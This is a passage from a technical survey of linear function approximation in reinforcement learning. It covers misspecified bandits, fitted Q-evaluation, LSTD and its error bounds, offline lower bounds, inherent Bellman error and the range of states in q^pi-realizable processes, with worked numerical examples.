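Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, find a threshold of the same order when the available actions change from round to round. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap between the best action and any worse one. If $\eta$ is below order $\Delta/\sqrt d$, their algorithm has regret of order $d^2/\Delta$ up to logarithms, the same as for an exactly linear model. Above that order, efficient learning is impossible in the worst case. The algorithm uses a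 round for regression only if the prediction at that round's feature vector is still highly uncertain.

The misfit also matters less for actions that are clearly bad. In *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, Liu, Yin and Wang (2023) allow an error at each action proportional to how far that action falls short of the best. With a factor of 0.7, the model may be off by up to 7 for an action that is 10 worse than the best, but it must be exact for the best action. If the factor is small enough, the unmodified LinUCB algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt n$, even though the largest error can be large.

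*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2026) sets no limit on the size of the error. If the least-squares fit ranks the best action first for every possible division of the samples among the actions, then LinUCB and a rule that takes the action with the highest prediction but sometimes explores at random both have regret of order $\sqrt n$.

The example has two actions, each with a single feature, equal to 3 for the first and 1 for the second. However the samples are divided between them, the fitted weight lies between $\mu_1/3$ and $\mu_2$. If both rewards are positive, the weight is also positive, so the fit ranks the first action higher.

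| Rewards | Misspecification $\eta$ | Gap | Action the fit prefers | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 3 | 2.75 | 17 | first | yes |
| 20 and 18 | 8.5 | 2 | first | yes |
| 1 and 4 | 2.75 | 3 | first | no |

The first two rows come from Banerjee and Gopalan. In the second, the misspecification is more than four times the gap, but the learner chooses correctly. In the third row, calculated in the same way, the gap is larger than the misspecification, but the learner always chooses the wrong action. A gap larger than $\eta$ is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing the right action.

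With $d$ features, the condition reduces to a finite check. Every least-squares fit is a weighted average of the fits that match $d$ actions exactly, so the condition holds if each of those exact fits ranks the best action first. The check can be used to explain why an inaccurate model led to good decisions, but a learner cannot use it in advance because it requires the true mean rewards of all actions, which the learner does not have.

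## Targets built from estimated values of later states

One-step targets avoid the high variance of importance-weighted returns, because they use a single recorded transition, whose probabilities do not depend on the policy. In exchange, the conditional mean of the target now contains the learner's own estimate $\hat q$:

$$(T^\pi\hat q)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\hat q(s',a')\,\Big|\,s,a\Big].$$

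This function is the Bellman backup of $\hat q$ under $\pi$. If $\hat q$ equals $q^\pi$, its backup does too, and realizability of $q^\pi$ is enough. But $\hat q$ comes from an earlier fit and contains errors, so the next regression has to represent the backup of a slightly wrong function, and that backup may not be linear even if $q^\pi$ is.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation is the direct way to use one-step targets. In an episodic process it works backward from step $H$, where it regresses the rewards on the features. At each earlier step it adds the previous fit's value estimate for the next state to each recorded reward, and regresses these sums on the features. In a discounted process there is only one weight vector, and the algorithm repeats the same regression for many rounds. Other names for it are fitted Q-iteration and least-squares policy evaluation.

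Let $\Pi f$ be the best linear fit to a function $f$ under the data distribution. With unlimited data, the error at step $h$ is

$$\hat q_h-q^\pi_h=\Pi\big(T^\pi\hat q_{h+1}-T^\pi q^\pi_{h+1}\big)+\big(\Pi q^\pi_h-q^\pi_h\big).$$

Let $e_h$ be the largest absolute error at step $h$. The difference between the two backups is an average of errors at the next step, so it is at most $e_{h+1}$. Fitting it can enlarge it by the Lebesgue constant $\Lambda$, the factor that also governs ordinary misspecified regression. The second term is at most $(1+\Lambda)\eta$. Therefore

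$$e_h\le\Lambda\,e_{h+1}+(1+\Lambda)\,\eta .$$

The error bound for regression on returns has only the second term. For $\Lambda=1.5$ and 20 steps, this bound is $2.5\eta$, while the bound for fitted Q-evaluation is about $16{,}600\eta$. If the features are indicators of the cells of a partition, then $\Lambda=1$, so the errors in fitted Q-evaluation add up instead of multiplying, and its bound for 20 steps is $40\eta$.

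When $\eta=0$, the limit is exact for any fixed $H$, so the method is consistent. With finite data, however, each fit has a sampling error that later regressions multiply in the same way, so the method may need exponentially many samples.

*RL with Linear Features*, by Brantley and Kakade, compares learning the optimal values with and without completeness. Under completeness, the backup of every linear function is linear, so the difference between two backups is linear too. Fitting leaves this difference unchanged, so $e_h\le e_{h+1}$ and the error is no longer multiplied at each step. To evaluate a single policy, the learner needs this property only for backups under that policy, a condition called policy completeness.

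### Solving for the fixed point

In a discounted process, let $\varphi_+$ be the feature vector of the next state and the action that $\pi$ takes there. Write $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\varphi\varphi^\top]$ and $\Sigma_+=\mathbb{E}[\varphi\varphi_+^\top]$. If $q^\pi=\varphi^\top\theta^*$, each round of fitted Q-evaluation with unlimited data multiplies the weight error by a fixed matrix:

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*=\gamma\,\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_+\,(\theta_t-\theta^*).$$

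*A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this matrix enlarges errors, using the same features as the earlier two-pair example. State $s_0$ has feature 1 and leads to $s_1$, which has feature 2 and leads back to itself. There is one action, and every reward is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so all values are zero and $\theta^*=0$.

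Let $p$ be the share of the data from $s_0$. The error multiplier is

$$\gamma\,\frac{4-2p}{4-3p},$$

which is 1.52 for $p=\gamma=0.9$. A weight error of 0.01 grows to 0.67 after ten rounds and to 45 after twenty. With a current weight of $\theta$, both states have the same one-step target, $2\gamma\theta$, but a linear function must predict twice as much for $s_1$ as for $s_0$. The fit mostly serves $s_0$, because that state supplies most of the data, and so it raises the prediction for $s_1$, which is the source of the next targets. If fewer than a third of the observations come from $s_0$, the multiplier is below 1 and the error dies out. Adding a constant feature also cures the problem, as it did for regression on returns.

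Least-squares temporal differences, or LSTD, skips the rounds and solves directly for the weights that reproduce themselves:

$$\theta_{\text{LSTD}}=(\Sigma-\gamma\Sigma_+)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi\,r].$$

In practice, LSTD replaces the expectations with sample averages. If fitted Q-evaluation converges, it converges to this solution, but LSTD can succeed even when fitted Q-evaluation diverges. In the example with $p=\gamma=0.9$, the matrix is the scalar $1.3-1.98=-0.68$. LSTD can divide by this without difficulty, and 10,000 transitions give a weight with a typical error of about 0.017.

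LSTD fails when the matrix is singular. For $p=0.9$ this happens at $\gamma=13/22\approx0.59$, where every weight reproduces itself and the equation determines nothing.

Misspecification affects the two kinds of target differently. If $p=\gamma=0.9$ as before, but the rewards are $-1.7$ in $s_0$ and 0.3 in $s_1$, the values are 1 and 3. Regression on returns had a largest error of 0.69 for these values, about twice $\eta$. LSTD gives a weight of 2.16, so it predicts 2.16 and 4.32, with a largest error of 1.32, about four times $\eta$.

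### When linear estimators succeed

For a linear $q^\pi$, Perdomo and colleagues find the exact conditions under which each method works. Fitted Q-evaluation requires stability, meaning that every eigenvalue of $\gamma\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_+$ is less than 1 in absolute value. LSTD only requires $\Sigma-\gamma\Sigma_+$ to be invertible. Both also require $\Sigma$ to have full rank, apart from redundant features. Stability implies invertibility, because it rules out an eigenvalue of 1.

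Two familiar assumptions each imply stability. One is policy completeness, under which a round shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least $\gamma$. The other is low distribution shift. Let $\kappa$ be the smallest number for which

$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi_+\varphi_+^\top]\preceq\kappa\,\Sigma .$$

In words, the mean square of any linear function at the next pairs is at most $\kappa$ times its mean square at the recorded pairs. Least squares never increases the root-mean-square size of its target, so one round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma\sqrt\kappa$. The condition $\kappa<1/\gamma^2$ therefore makes the error shrink every round. If the data come from the long-run distribution of $\pi$ itself, $\kappa=1$.

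Neither assumption is necessary for fitted Q-evaluation to converge. In the two-state example with $p=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.9$, completeness fails and $\kappa$ is 1.29, which exceeds $1/\gamma^2$, about 1.23. Fitted Q-evaluation still converges because the multiplier, 0.987, is below 1.

Stability is nearly necessary for fitted Q-evaluation. If some eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value, the variance of the method's estimate grows exponentially with the number of rounds, even when $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma_+$ are exact and only the reward estimates are noisy.

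Invertibility is necessary for every method that uses the data only through the averages $\Sigma$, $\Sigma_+$ and $\mathbb{E}[\varphi r]$. When it fails, some other reward function gives the same averages but different values. For $p=0.9$ and $\gamma=13/22$, average rewards of $-2/11$ in $s_0$ and $9/11$ in $s_1$ produce the values 1 and 2, but they give $\mathbb{E}[\varphi r]=0$, as zero average rewards do. More data cannot help such a method, but averaging the rewards in each state separately would reveal the difference.

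When LSTD does work, Perdomo and colleagues bound its average error by a quantity of order

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\sqrt{\frac{d\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $I-\gamma\Sigma^{-1/2}\Sigma_+\Sigma^{-1/2}$. This can be much better than a bound in terms of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose the data cover one state that repeats with probability at most 0.7 and otherwise leads to a state where all rewards are zero. Then $1/\sigma_{\min}$ is at most 4 however close $\gamma$ is to 1, while $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows without limit.

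### From one-step targets to full returns

When the data come from $\pi$ itself, the learner can choose any compromise between one-step targets and full returns. The usual family of targets has a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, unrelated to the regression penalty. After each observed reward, the sum continues with probability $\lambda$. Otherwise it stops, and the estimated value of the next state replaces the remaining rewards. The target is the average of this sum over the random stopping points, which the algorithm computes without sampling them. It equals the one-step target at $\lambda=0$ and the full return at $\lambda=1$.

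LSTD($\lambda$) applies this to a single long trajectory with states $x_1,x_2,\dots$ and features of states. It keeps a running sum of past feature vectors, the eligibility trace $z_i=\sum_{k\le i}(\lambda\gamma)^{i-k}\varphi(x_k)$, and solves

$$\Big(\sum_i z_i\big(\varphi(x_i)-\gamma\varphi(x_{i+1})\big)^\top\Big)\theta=\sum_i z_i\,r_i .$$

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved convergence and an error bound for a related algorithm that updates its weights after every transition. Tagorti and Scherrer (2014), in *Rate of Convergence and Error Bounds for LSTD(λ)*, state the bound for the limit $v_\lambda$ of LSTD($\lambda$):

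$$\|v^\pi-v_\lambda\|_\mu\le\frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\|v^\pi-\Pi v^\pi\|_\mu .$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_\mu$ is the root-mean-square size, with states weighted by their long-run distribution $\mu$. The norm on the right is the error of the best linear fit, which is at most $\eta$. For $\gamma=0.99$, the factor falls from $1/0.01=100$ at $\lambda=0$ to $0.01/0.01=1$ at $\lambda=1$.

The proof is short. Moving one step along the trajectory does not increase the root-mean-square size of a function, because the next state has the same distribution $\mu$. The backup with parameter $\lambda$ therefore shrinks errors by a factor of

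$$k=\frac{(1-\lambda)\gamma}{1-\lambda\gamma}.$$

The total error is the sum of the best fit's error and a second part whose size is at most $k$ times that of the total error. The total error is therefore at most $1/(1-k)$ times the best fit's error. Because the two parts are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem lowers this factor to $1/\sqrt{1-k^2}$. At $\lambda=0$, where $k=0.99$, the factor drops from 100 to 7.1.

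Larger values of $\lambda$ have a cost, because longer sums contain more random rewards. In Tagorti and Scherrer's bound on the sampling error, the leading term contains the factor

$$\sqrt{1+\Big\lceil\frac{\log(n-1)}{\log(1/(\lambda\gamma))}\Big\rceil},$$

which rises with $\lambda$. The last column of the table gives this factor for $n=10{,}001$.

| $\lambda$ | Error factor, simple bound | Error factor, sharper bound | Sampling-error factor |
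|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 2.4 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 21 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 |

These are upper bounds, so they do not identify the best $\lambda$ for a given problem. Tagorti and Scherrer also simulated 1,000 random processes with 100 states, 20 random features and $\gamma=0.99$. The $\lambda$ with the smallest average error approached 1 as the number of samples grew.

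The proof fails for data from another distribution, because moving from states to their successors can then increase the root-mean-square error. In the two-state example with $p=0.9$, most transitions lead from $s_0$, where the value error equals the weight error, to $s_1$, where it is twice the weight error. Targets that sum rewards over more steps would also need importance weights if the data came from another policy.

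### The smallest possible error factor

Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023) show in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* that LSTD's error under misspecification is mostly not a defect of the algorithm. They assume unlimited data in the form of separate transitions and ask how small any estimator can keep the ratio of its error to that of the best linear fit. As in the $\lambda$ bounds, features are defined on states and the policy is fixed.

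The answer depends on whether the data include every state and whether the learner can identify states or has access only to their features. Let $P$ be the operator that averages a function over the next state, and let $A=\Sigma-\gamma\Sigma_+$ be the matrix that LSTD inverts.

| Data | Root-mean-square error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Some states may be missing | $\sqrt{1+(\gamma\alpha/\beta)^2}$ | $1+(1+\gamma)/\sigma_{\min}(A)$ |
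| All states, learner sees only features | $\sqrt{1+(\gamma\alpha/\beta)^2}$ | $2/(1-\gamma)$ |
| All states, learner can identify them | 1 | 1 |

Here $\alpha=\|\Pi P\|_\mu$ is the largest factor by which moving one step ahead and then fitting can enlarge a function, where $\mu$ is now the data distribution, and $\beta$ is the smallest singular value of $\Sigma^{-1/2}A\Sigma^{-1/2}$. LSTD achieves the bounds given by the formulas that contain $A$ or $\beta$, and matching lower bounds show that these bounds are optimal up to constant factors when the amplification is large. In the two-state example with $p=\gamma=0.9$, the root-mean-square formula gives 5.3, and the actual ratio is 4.5.

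The ratio can become infinite for two reasons. First, recorded transitions may lead to states that are missing from the data. If the only recorded state leads to a state whose reward nobody observed, no estimator can find its value, and $\alpha$ is infinite. The second reason appears in a process that Amortila and colleagues construct with three recorded and two unrecorded states, where $\alpha$ is finite but $\beta=0$. Changing the two unknown rewards moves the true value function along the single feature, so infinitely many value functions are exactly linear and consistent with the data, and the learner cannot tell which is correct.

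A different estimator is optimal for the largest error (second row). It treats all states with the same feature vector as one state, estimates the rewards and transitions of this smaller process, and solves it. Its factor of $2/(1-\gamma)$ is 200 for $\gamma=0.99$, but it stays finite when $A$ is singular. But the number of samples it needs grows with the number of distinct feature vectors, so the method loses the main advantage of linear prediction. The last row has the same limitation, because achieving a factor of 1 requires learning the whole process state by state.

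### Exponentially many samples despite good features

Those factors apply in the limit of unlimited data. With finite data, sampling error can multiply at every step, even if every policy's value function is exactly linear in the features. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that any algorithm may need on the order of $(d/2)^H$ separate transitions to estimate a policy's value to constant accuracy under this condition. The bound holds even when the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix is $1/d$, which is the best possible coverage for feature vectors of length at most 1.

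The construction has two actions. Write $m=d/2$. Each step has $m$ ordinary states and one special state.

- In ordinary state $c$, the first action has the feature vector $e_c$ and leads to the next special state. The second has the vector $e_{m+c}$ and leads to the next ordinary state $c$.
- In the special state, both actions have the vector $(e_1+\dots+e_m)/\sqrt m$ and lead to the next special state.
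- The data contain every ordinary pair equally often and no special state.

At the last step, each ordinary state gives a reward of $+1$ or $-1$ with mean $r_0$. By linearity, the special state then has value $m\cdot r_0/\sqrt m=r_0\sqrt m$. One step earlier, the first action in every ordinary state leads to that special state, so each ordinary state also has value $r_0\sqrt m$, and the special state at that step must have value $r_0m$. Rewards in the special states make up the differences. After $H$ steps, the special state at the start has value $r_0m^{H/2}$.

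Suppose $r_0$ is either 0 or $m^{-H/2}$. The starting value is then either 0 or 1, but the only difference in the data is a bias of $m^{-H/2}$ in the coin tosses at the last step. Detecting that bias takes on the order of $m^H$ tosses. For $H=10$, this is about a million tosses when $d=8$ and ten billion when $d=20$.

The special state corresponds to the vector $(0.1,\dots,0.1)$ in the earlier regression example, but here the amplification repeats because the value of each special state becomes the target for the whole previous step. The process has only about $dH/2$ states, so the difficulty does not come from its size. The process violates completeness by a constant amount, because only the true weights at one step produce linear targets at the step before.

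Wang and colleagues also give an upper bound on the squared error of fitted Q-evaluation. The bound is proportional to $C_1C_2\cdots C_H$, where $C_h$ compares the features one step ahead with those in the data, as $\kappa$ does. For $H=20$, the product is about 6.7 if every factor is 1.1 and about a million if every factor is 2. In the hard example, most factors are about $d/2$.

The lower bound does not apply to a learner that can start rollouts of $\pi$ from state-action pairs of its choice. Regression on the returns from those rollouts needs only polynomially many samples. The bound also concerns separate transitions, not complete recorded trajectories. One policy could not have produced all of these transitions, since the first action always leads to a special state that the data leave out.

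### Guarantees in terms of inherent Bellman error

A learner searching for the best policy uses the largest estimate in the next state, so it needs completeness for the backup with a maximum. Let $\varepsilon$ be the inherent Bellman error, the largest distance between such a backup of a linear function and the nearest linear function. Each regression then adds an error of at most $(1+\Lambda)\varepsilon$, and taking a maximum does not enlarge the errors from later steps:

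$$e_h\le e_{h+1}+(1+\Lambda)\,\varepsilon .$$

For 20 steps and $\Lambda=1.5$, the total is at most $50\varepsilon$. If the data cover the whole state space, the resulting policy's loss is also proportional to $\varepsilon$, with a factor polynomial in $d$ and $H$. ELEANOR, the online algorithm of Zanette and colleagues, has the same linear dependence on $\varepsilon$.

Recorded data usually cover only what reasonable policies do. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, assume only that the data cover the average feature vectors of some comparison policy. Their polynomial-time algorithm returns a policy whose expected loss relative to that comparison policy is at most

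$$\mathcal C\cdot\mathrm{poly}(d,H)\,\Big(\sqrt\varepsilon+\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big),$$

where $\mathcal C$ measures how well the data cover the comparison policy. They also prove that no algorithm can improve the square root, even for $d=H=2$ and four actions. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the square root is 0.01, a hundred times larger than $\varepsilon$.

The reason is that a tiny difference between features can decide which action looks best. Suppose two actions at the last step have the feature vectors $(1,\,1+\varepsilon/2)$ and $(-1,\,1-\varepsilon/2)$. The data determine the second weight, which is 1, but not the first, which may be 1 or $-1$. The comparison policy chooses each action with probability $1/2$, so its average vector is $(0,1)$ and its value is known to be about 1. A greedy learner that uses only the known weight picks the first action because it looks better by $\varepsilon$.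 If the unknown weight is $-1$, that action's value is only $\varepsilon/2$.

Tossing a coin fixes this case, but it loses more in states where the known advantage is larger. The full proof links a chain of about $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ states whose known advantages rise in steps of order $\varepsilon$. With an inherent Bellman error of $\varepsilon$, the transitions can be chosen so that the learner can't tell which of two neighboring states it will reach, so it can't behave very differently in them. It must randomize at one end of the chain, and it loses about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ somewhere along the chain.

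Golowich and Moitra's algorithm uses this kind of randomization. Its policies add Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to a weight vector and choose the best action for the noisy weights. For small $\sigma$, backups under such a policy are linear up to an error of order $\varepsilon/\sigma$. More noise makes the targets easier to fit but the policy less greedy, and $\sigma\approx\sqrt\varepsilon$ balances the two. The comparison policy in the lower bound is not optimal, and Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the loss can be linear in $\varepsilon$ when the data cover an optimal policy.

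*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies problems such as inventory control, where the only unknown is a process, like demand, that actions do not affect. Exploration is easy in this setting, and a purely greedy learner has polynomial regret, but the analysis still assumes a closure condition on how backups pass through the linear fit.

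### Experiments with pre-trained features

Lower bounds describe the worst case, so features from a trained neural network might behave better. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues tested this on six standard control tasks in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021). They trained a network on each task with an online algorithm, used the final policy as the target policy to evaluate, and took the last hidden layer of the value network as the features. They started every dataset with one million samples from the target policy, then added samples from random actions or from one of four weaker policies.

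More data made LSTD's value estimates worse on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimates, averaged over five repetitions. The true values average 321 for Hopper and 337 for Walker2d.

| Random samples added | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

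Fitted Q-evaluation could fail completely. With one million samples from a weaker policy, its error exceeded 1,000 in 9 of the 24 combinations of task and policy. The error was smaller than the difference in value between the target policy and the weaker one in only 5 combinations, 4 of them on the HalfCheetah task. Replacing the network's features with random Fourier features gave the same general pattern.

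The conditions for these results were unusually favorable. At least a third of the data came from the target policy. For each setting, the researchers tried five regression penalties and reported the one with the smallest true error, which an offline learner could not identify. A learner with the complete trajectories could also have ignored the added data and regressed on the target policy's own returns.

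The experiments do not separate error amplification from misspecification. Low error on the target policy's data shows that the features fit its values in the states it visits, but the random trajectories add other states, where the fit may be poor. The same paper includes a simulation without misspecification, in which the values are exactly linear in 100 random features and the rewards and transitions contain no noise. With 100 or 200 data points and $\gamma=0.99$, the error of fitted Q-evaluation still grew exponentially over 100 rounds, though more slowly with 200 points. The control-task results show that the instability occurs outside constructed examples, but they date from 2021 and concern small networks, so they do not show how common it is with current features.

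## States where the choice of action barely matters

One-step targets can have a nonlinear mean even when every policy's action values are exactly linear in the features. Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2023), in *Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs*, trace this failure entirely to states where all actions have nearly the same value, whatever policy the learner follows afterwards. If the learner follows a fixed policy through those states and adds up the rewards on the way, the remaining process is a linear MDP, where bootstrapped targets have linear means for any value estimate.

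### A process with one feature

Their example has four states, $u_1$ to $u_4$, a single feature, and deterministic rewards and transitions.

| Step | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Feature | $q^\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $u_1$ | first | 1 | $u_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | $u_1$ | second | 0.5 | $u_3$ | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | $u_2$ | either | 0 | $u_4$ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | $u_3$ | either | 0.5 | $u_4$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
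| 3 | $u_4$ | either | 0 | end | 0 | 0 |

Both routes give a total reward of 1, so the action values are the same under every policy. A weight of 1 reproduces these values at every step, so regression on full returns is exact.

The process is not a linear MDP, because the two actions in $u_1$ have the same feature but different rewards and next states. A linear function has to predict the same reward for both actions. The true rewards are 1 and 0.5, so the best prediction is 0.75, which is off by 0.25 for each.

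With the correct values at step 2, the two one-step targets are $1+0$ and $0.5+0.5$, so both equal 1. But suppose the weight estimated at step 2 is 1.4 instead of 1. The estimate for $u_3$ rises to 0.7 while the one for $u_2$ stays at 0, so the targets become 1 and 1.2. The best linear fit is 1.1, with an error of 0.1. In general, an error of $e$ in the value of $u_3$ causes a misfit of $|e|/2$ one step earlier.

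Skipping $u_2$ and $u_3$ removes the problem. The learner takes the first action in either state, adds up the rewards, and uses a value estimate only when it reaches $u_4$. The targets for the two actions in $u_1$ are then

$$1+0+\hat v(u_4)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5+0.5+\hat v(u_4),$$

which are equal for any estimate $\hat v(u_4)$. In the reduced process, both actions in $u_1$ pay 1 and lead to $u_4$, as a linear MDP requires. The actions in $u_1$ are also interchangeable. If $u_1$ came later in a longer episode, the learner could skip it too, and the reduced process would no longer contain the two actions whose rewards the feature cannot distinguish.

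The same repair works in the earlier example with states $s_1$ to $s_4$. Regression on six episodes gave estimates of 0.67 for $s_2$ and 1.33 for $s_3$. With these estimates, the one-step targets in $s_1$ are 1.67 for going left and 1.33 for going right, although both actions have the same features, $(1,0)$. If the learner skips $s_2$ and $s_3$, both targets are $1+\hat v(s_4)$. It should not skip $s_4$, because the action there changes the reward by 1. Skipping $s_4$ would turn the target into a full return of the policy that generated the data.

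### The range of a state

Let $\Theta_h$ be the set of weight vectors that fit the action values of all policies at step $h$. Weisz and colleagues define the range of a state at that step as

$$\operatorname{range}(s)=\sup_{\theta\in\Theta_h}\ \max_{a,a'}\ \big(\varphi(s,a)-\varphi(s,a')\big)^\top\theta .$$

This is the largest difference in predicted value that the choice of action in $s$ can make under any policy. True values can differ from the predictions by up to $\eta$, so for every policy and action

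$$v^\pi(s)-q^\pi(s,a)\le\operatorname{range}(s)+2\eta .$$

All the states $u_1$ to $u_4$ have range zero. In the earlier example, $s_4$ has range 1 and the other states have range zero.

The range is a worst case over policies, so a low range means that the actions have similar values under every policy, not only under good ones. Suppose two doors lead to equal rewards for a competent policy, but a careless policy could lose the reward behind one of them. The state where the agent chooses a door then has a high range.

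High-range states cannot cause the nonlinearity, and a short argument explains why. Let $x$ be a state at the next step where, for some way of continuing, one action is better than another by $g>0$. Take two policies that continue in this way and differ only in $x$, where one takes the better action and the other the worse. For any pair $(s,a)$ at the current step, their action values differ by $g\,P(x\mid s,a)$. If both action-value functions are exactly linear, with weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$, then

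$$P(x\mid s,a)=\frac{\varphi(s,a)^\top(\theta-\theta')}{g},$$

so the probability of moving to $x$ is linear in the features. If $g=0$, the two policies have identical values and the argument says nothing about $P(x\mid s,a)$. The relevant ranges are those of the states an action leads to. The range of $u_1$ itself has no bearing on whether its rewards and transitions are linear.

The earlier counterexamples fit this pattern. In the zero-reward process of Zanette and colleagues, every state has range zero. On their line of positions, every state in which the learner has already forfeited the reward also has range zero. In the example by Ke and colleagues, the two states that break completeness have only one action each.

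### Describing the range with a few weight vectors

The definition of range involves all policies, which are too many to list. Weisz and colleagues show that a few policies are enough to approximate it. They choose these with a near-optimal design, as is done for bandit queries, but apply it to the weight vectors of policies instead of the feature vectors of actions.

As before, the design needs only $d_0=4d\log\log d+16$ vectors (rounded up), here $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_{d_0}$ from $\Theta_h$ with weights $\rho_i$. With $V=\sum_i\rho_i\theta_i\theta_i^\top$, every $\theta$ in $\Theta_h$ satisfies $\theta^\top V^{-1}\theta\le2d$ (with a pseudo-inverse if $V$ is singular). For any difference $x$ between two feature vectors,

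$$(x^\top\theta)^2\ \le\ (\theta^\top V^{-1}\theta)(x^\top Vx)\ \le\ 2d\sum_i\rho_i(x^\top\theta_i)^2\ \le\ 2d\max_i(x^\top\theta_i)^2 .$$

Write $\operatorname{range}_0(s)$ for the range computed from the design vectors alone. These vectors all belong to $\Theta_h$, so

$$\operatorname{range}_0(s)\le\operatorname{range}(s)\le\sqrt{2d}\,\operatorname{range}_0(s).$$

With 100 features, 627 vectors per step determine every state's range to within a factor of 14.1, however many states there are.

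The approximation can be nearly this poor. Suppose $\Theta_h$ is the unit ball in 100 dimensions and the design consists of the coordinate vectors with equal weights. For the feature difference $x=(0.1,\dots,0.1)$, every design vector gives a value difference of 0.1. The vector $x$ is itself in the ball and gives 1, so the approximation is too low by a factor of 10.

### Functions with linear expected values

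The argument for a single state $x$ does not extend directly to a function of all next states, because adding up one pair of policies per state also adds up their weights and misfits, and the total grows with the number of states. Weisz and colleagues avoid this growth by treating all the states of a step at once.

They call a function $f$ of the states at step $k$ $\alpha$-admissible if

$$|f(s)|\le\frac{\operatorname{range}_0(s)}{\alpha}\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ at that step.}$$

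An admissible function must be zero wherever $\operatorname{range}_0$ is zero and can be large only where the choice of action matters. Suppose every policy has a weight vector of norm at most $B$. Their lemma states that for any admissible $f$, any policy $\pi$ and any earlier step $h$, there is a vector $\theta_f$ such that, for all pairs $(s,a)$ at step $h$,

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(s_k)\mid s_h=s,a_h=a]-\varphi(s,a)^\top\theta_f\Big|\le\frac{5d_0\,\eta}{\alpha},\qquad \|\theta_f\|\le\frac{4d_0B}{\alpha}.$$

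The proof finds policies whose values differ by the expected value of $f$, up to a known factor. In the simplest case, the last step of an episode, suppose there are two states, $x$ and $y$, with two actions each. The rewards are 1 and 0 in $x$, and 0.5 and 0 in $y$, so the ranges are 1 and 0.5. Let $\eta=0$, $\alpha=1$, $f(x)=0.4$ and $f(y)=0.5$.

Both policies follow $\pi$ until the last step. There, the lower policy always takes the action with reward 0. The upper policy takes the better action with probability $f(s)/\operatorname{range}(s)$, which is 0.4 in $x$ and 1 in $y$. Its expected last reward is then exactly $f(s)$. If some earlier pair leads to $x$ with probability 0.7 and to $y$ with probability 0.3, the two policies' values for that pair differ by

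$$0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.5=0.43,$$

which is the expected value of $f$. All earlier rewards cancel. Both action-value functions are linear in the features, so their difference is too.

If $f(y)$ were 5, the better action in $y$ could not produce a difference that large, but $f$ would still be admissible for $\alpha=0.1$. The upper policy can then use the probabilities for $0.1f$, and multiplying the difference in values by 10 gives the expected value of $f$. This also multiplies the weights and any misfits by 10, hence the lemma's factor of $1/\alpha$. If the range of $y$ were zero, no positive $\alpha$ would make $f$ admissible.

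At an earlier step, the difference between two actions also depends on what the policy does later, and the continuation that makes this difference large may vary from state to state. A memoryless policy cannot base its later actions on which state it visited at step $k$. The proof therefore uses a separate pair of policies for each of the $d_0$ design vectors. It assigns each state at step $k$ to the design policy under which the choice of action there makes the largest difference. Both policies in pair $i$ follow $\pi$ before step $k$ and design policy $i$ afterwards. At step $k$ they differ only in the states assigned to $i$, where one of them mixes the better and worse actions. Each state contributes to exactly one pair, so the sum of the differences across the $d_0$ pairs is proportional to the expected value of $f$. Where $f$ is negative, the two actions swap roles.

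The constants come from summing $2d_0$ action-value functions, each with weights of norm at most $B$ and a misfit of at most $\eta$. Under misspecification, the predicted differences between actions only approximate the true ones, so the proof halves the mixing probabilities to allow for the error, which makes the final scaling factor $2/\alpha$. After scaling, the weights have norm at most $4d_0B/\alpha$. The proof also treats $f$ as zero in states where $|f(s)|<4\eta/\alpha$, which adds $2\eta$ to the misfit before scaling. The total misfit is therefore at most $4(d_0+1)\eta/\alpha$, which is below $5d_0\eta/\alpha$.

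If every state has a range of at least $\alpha$, the lemma covers every bounded function. In that case $\operatorname{range}_0(s)\ge\alpha/\sqrt{2d}$ everywhere, so any function with values between 0 and $H$ is admissible once $\alpha/(\sqrt{2d}\,H)$ replaces $\alpha$. Its expected value at the next state is therefore linear up to the corresponding error. Expected rewards are linear as well, because

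$$\mathbb{E}[r_h\mid s,a]=q^\pi(s,a)-\mathbb{E}[v^\pi(s_{h+1})\mid s,a]$$

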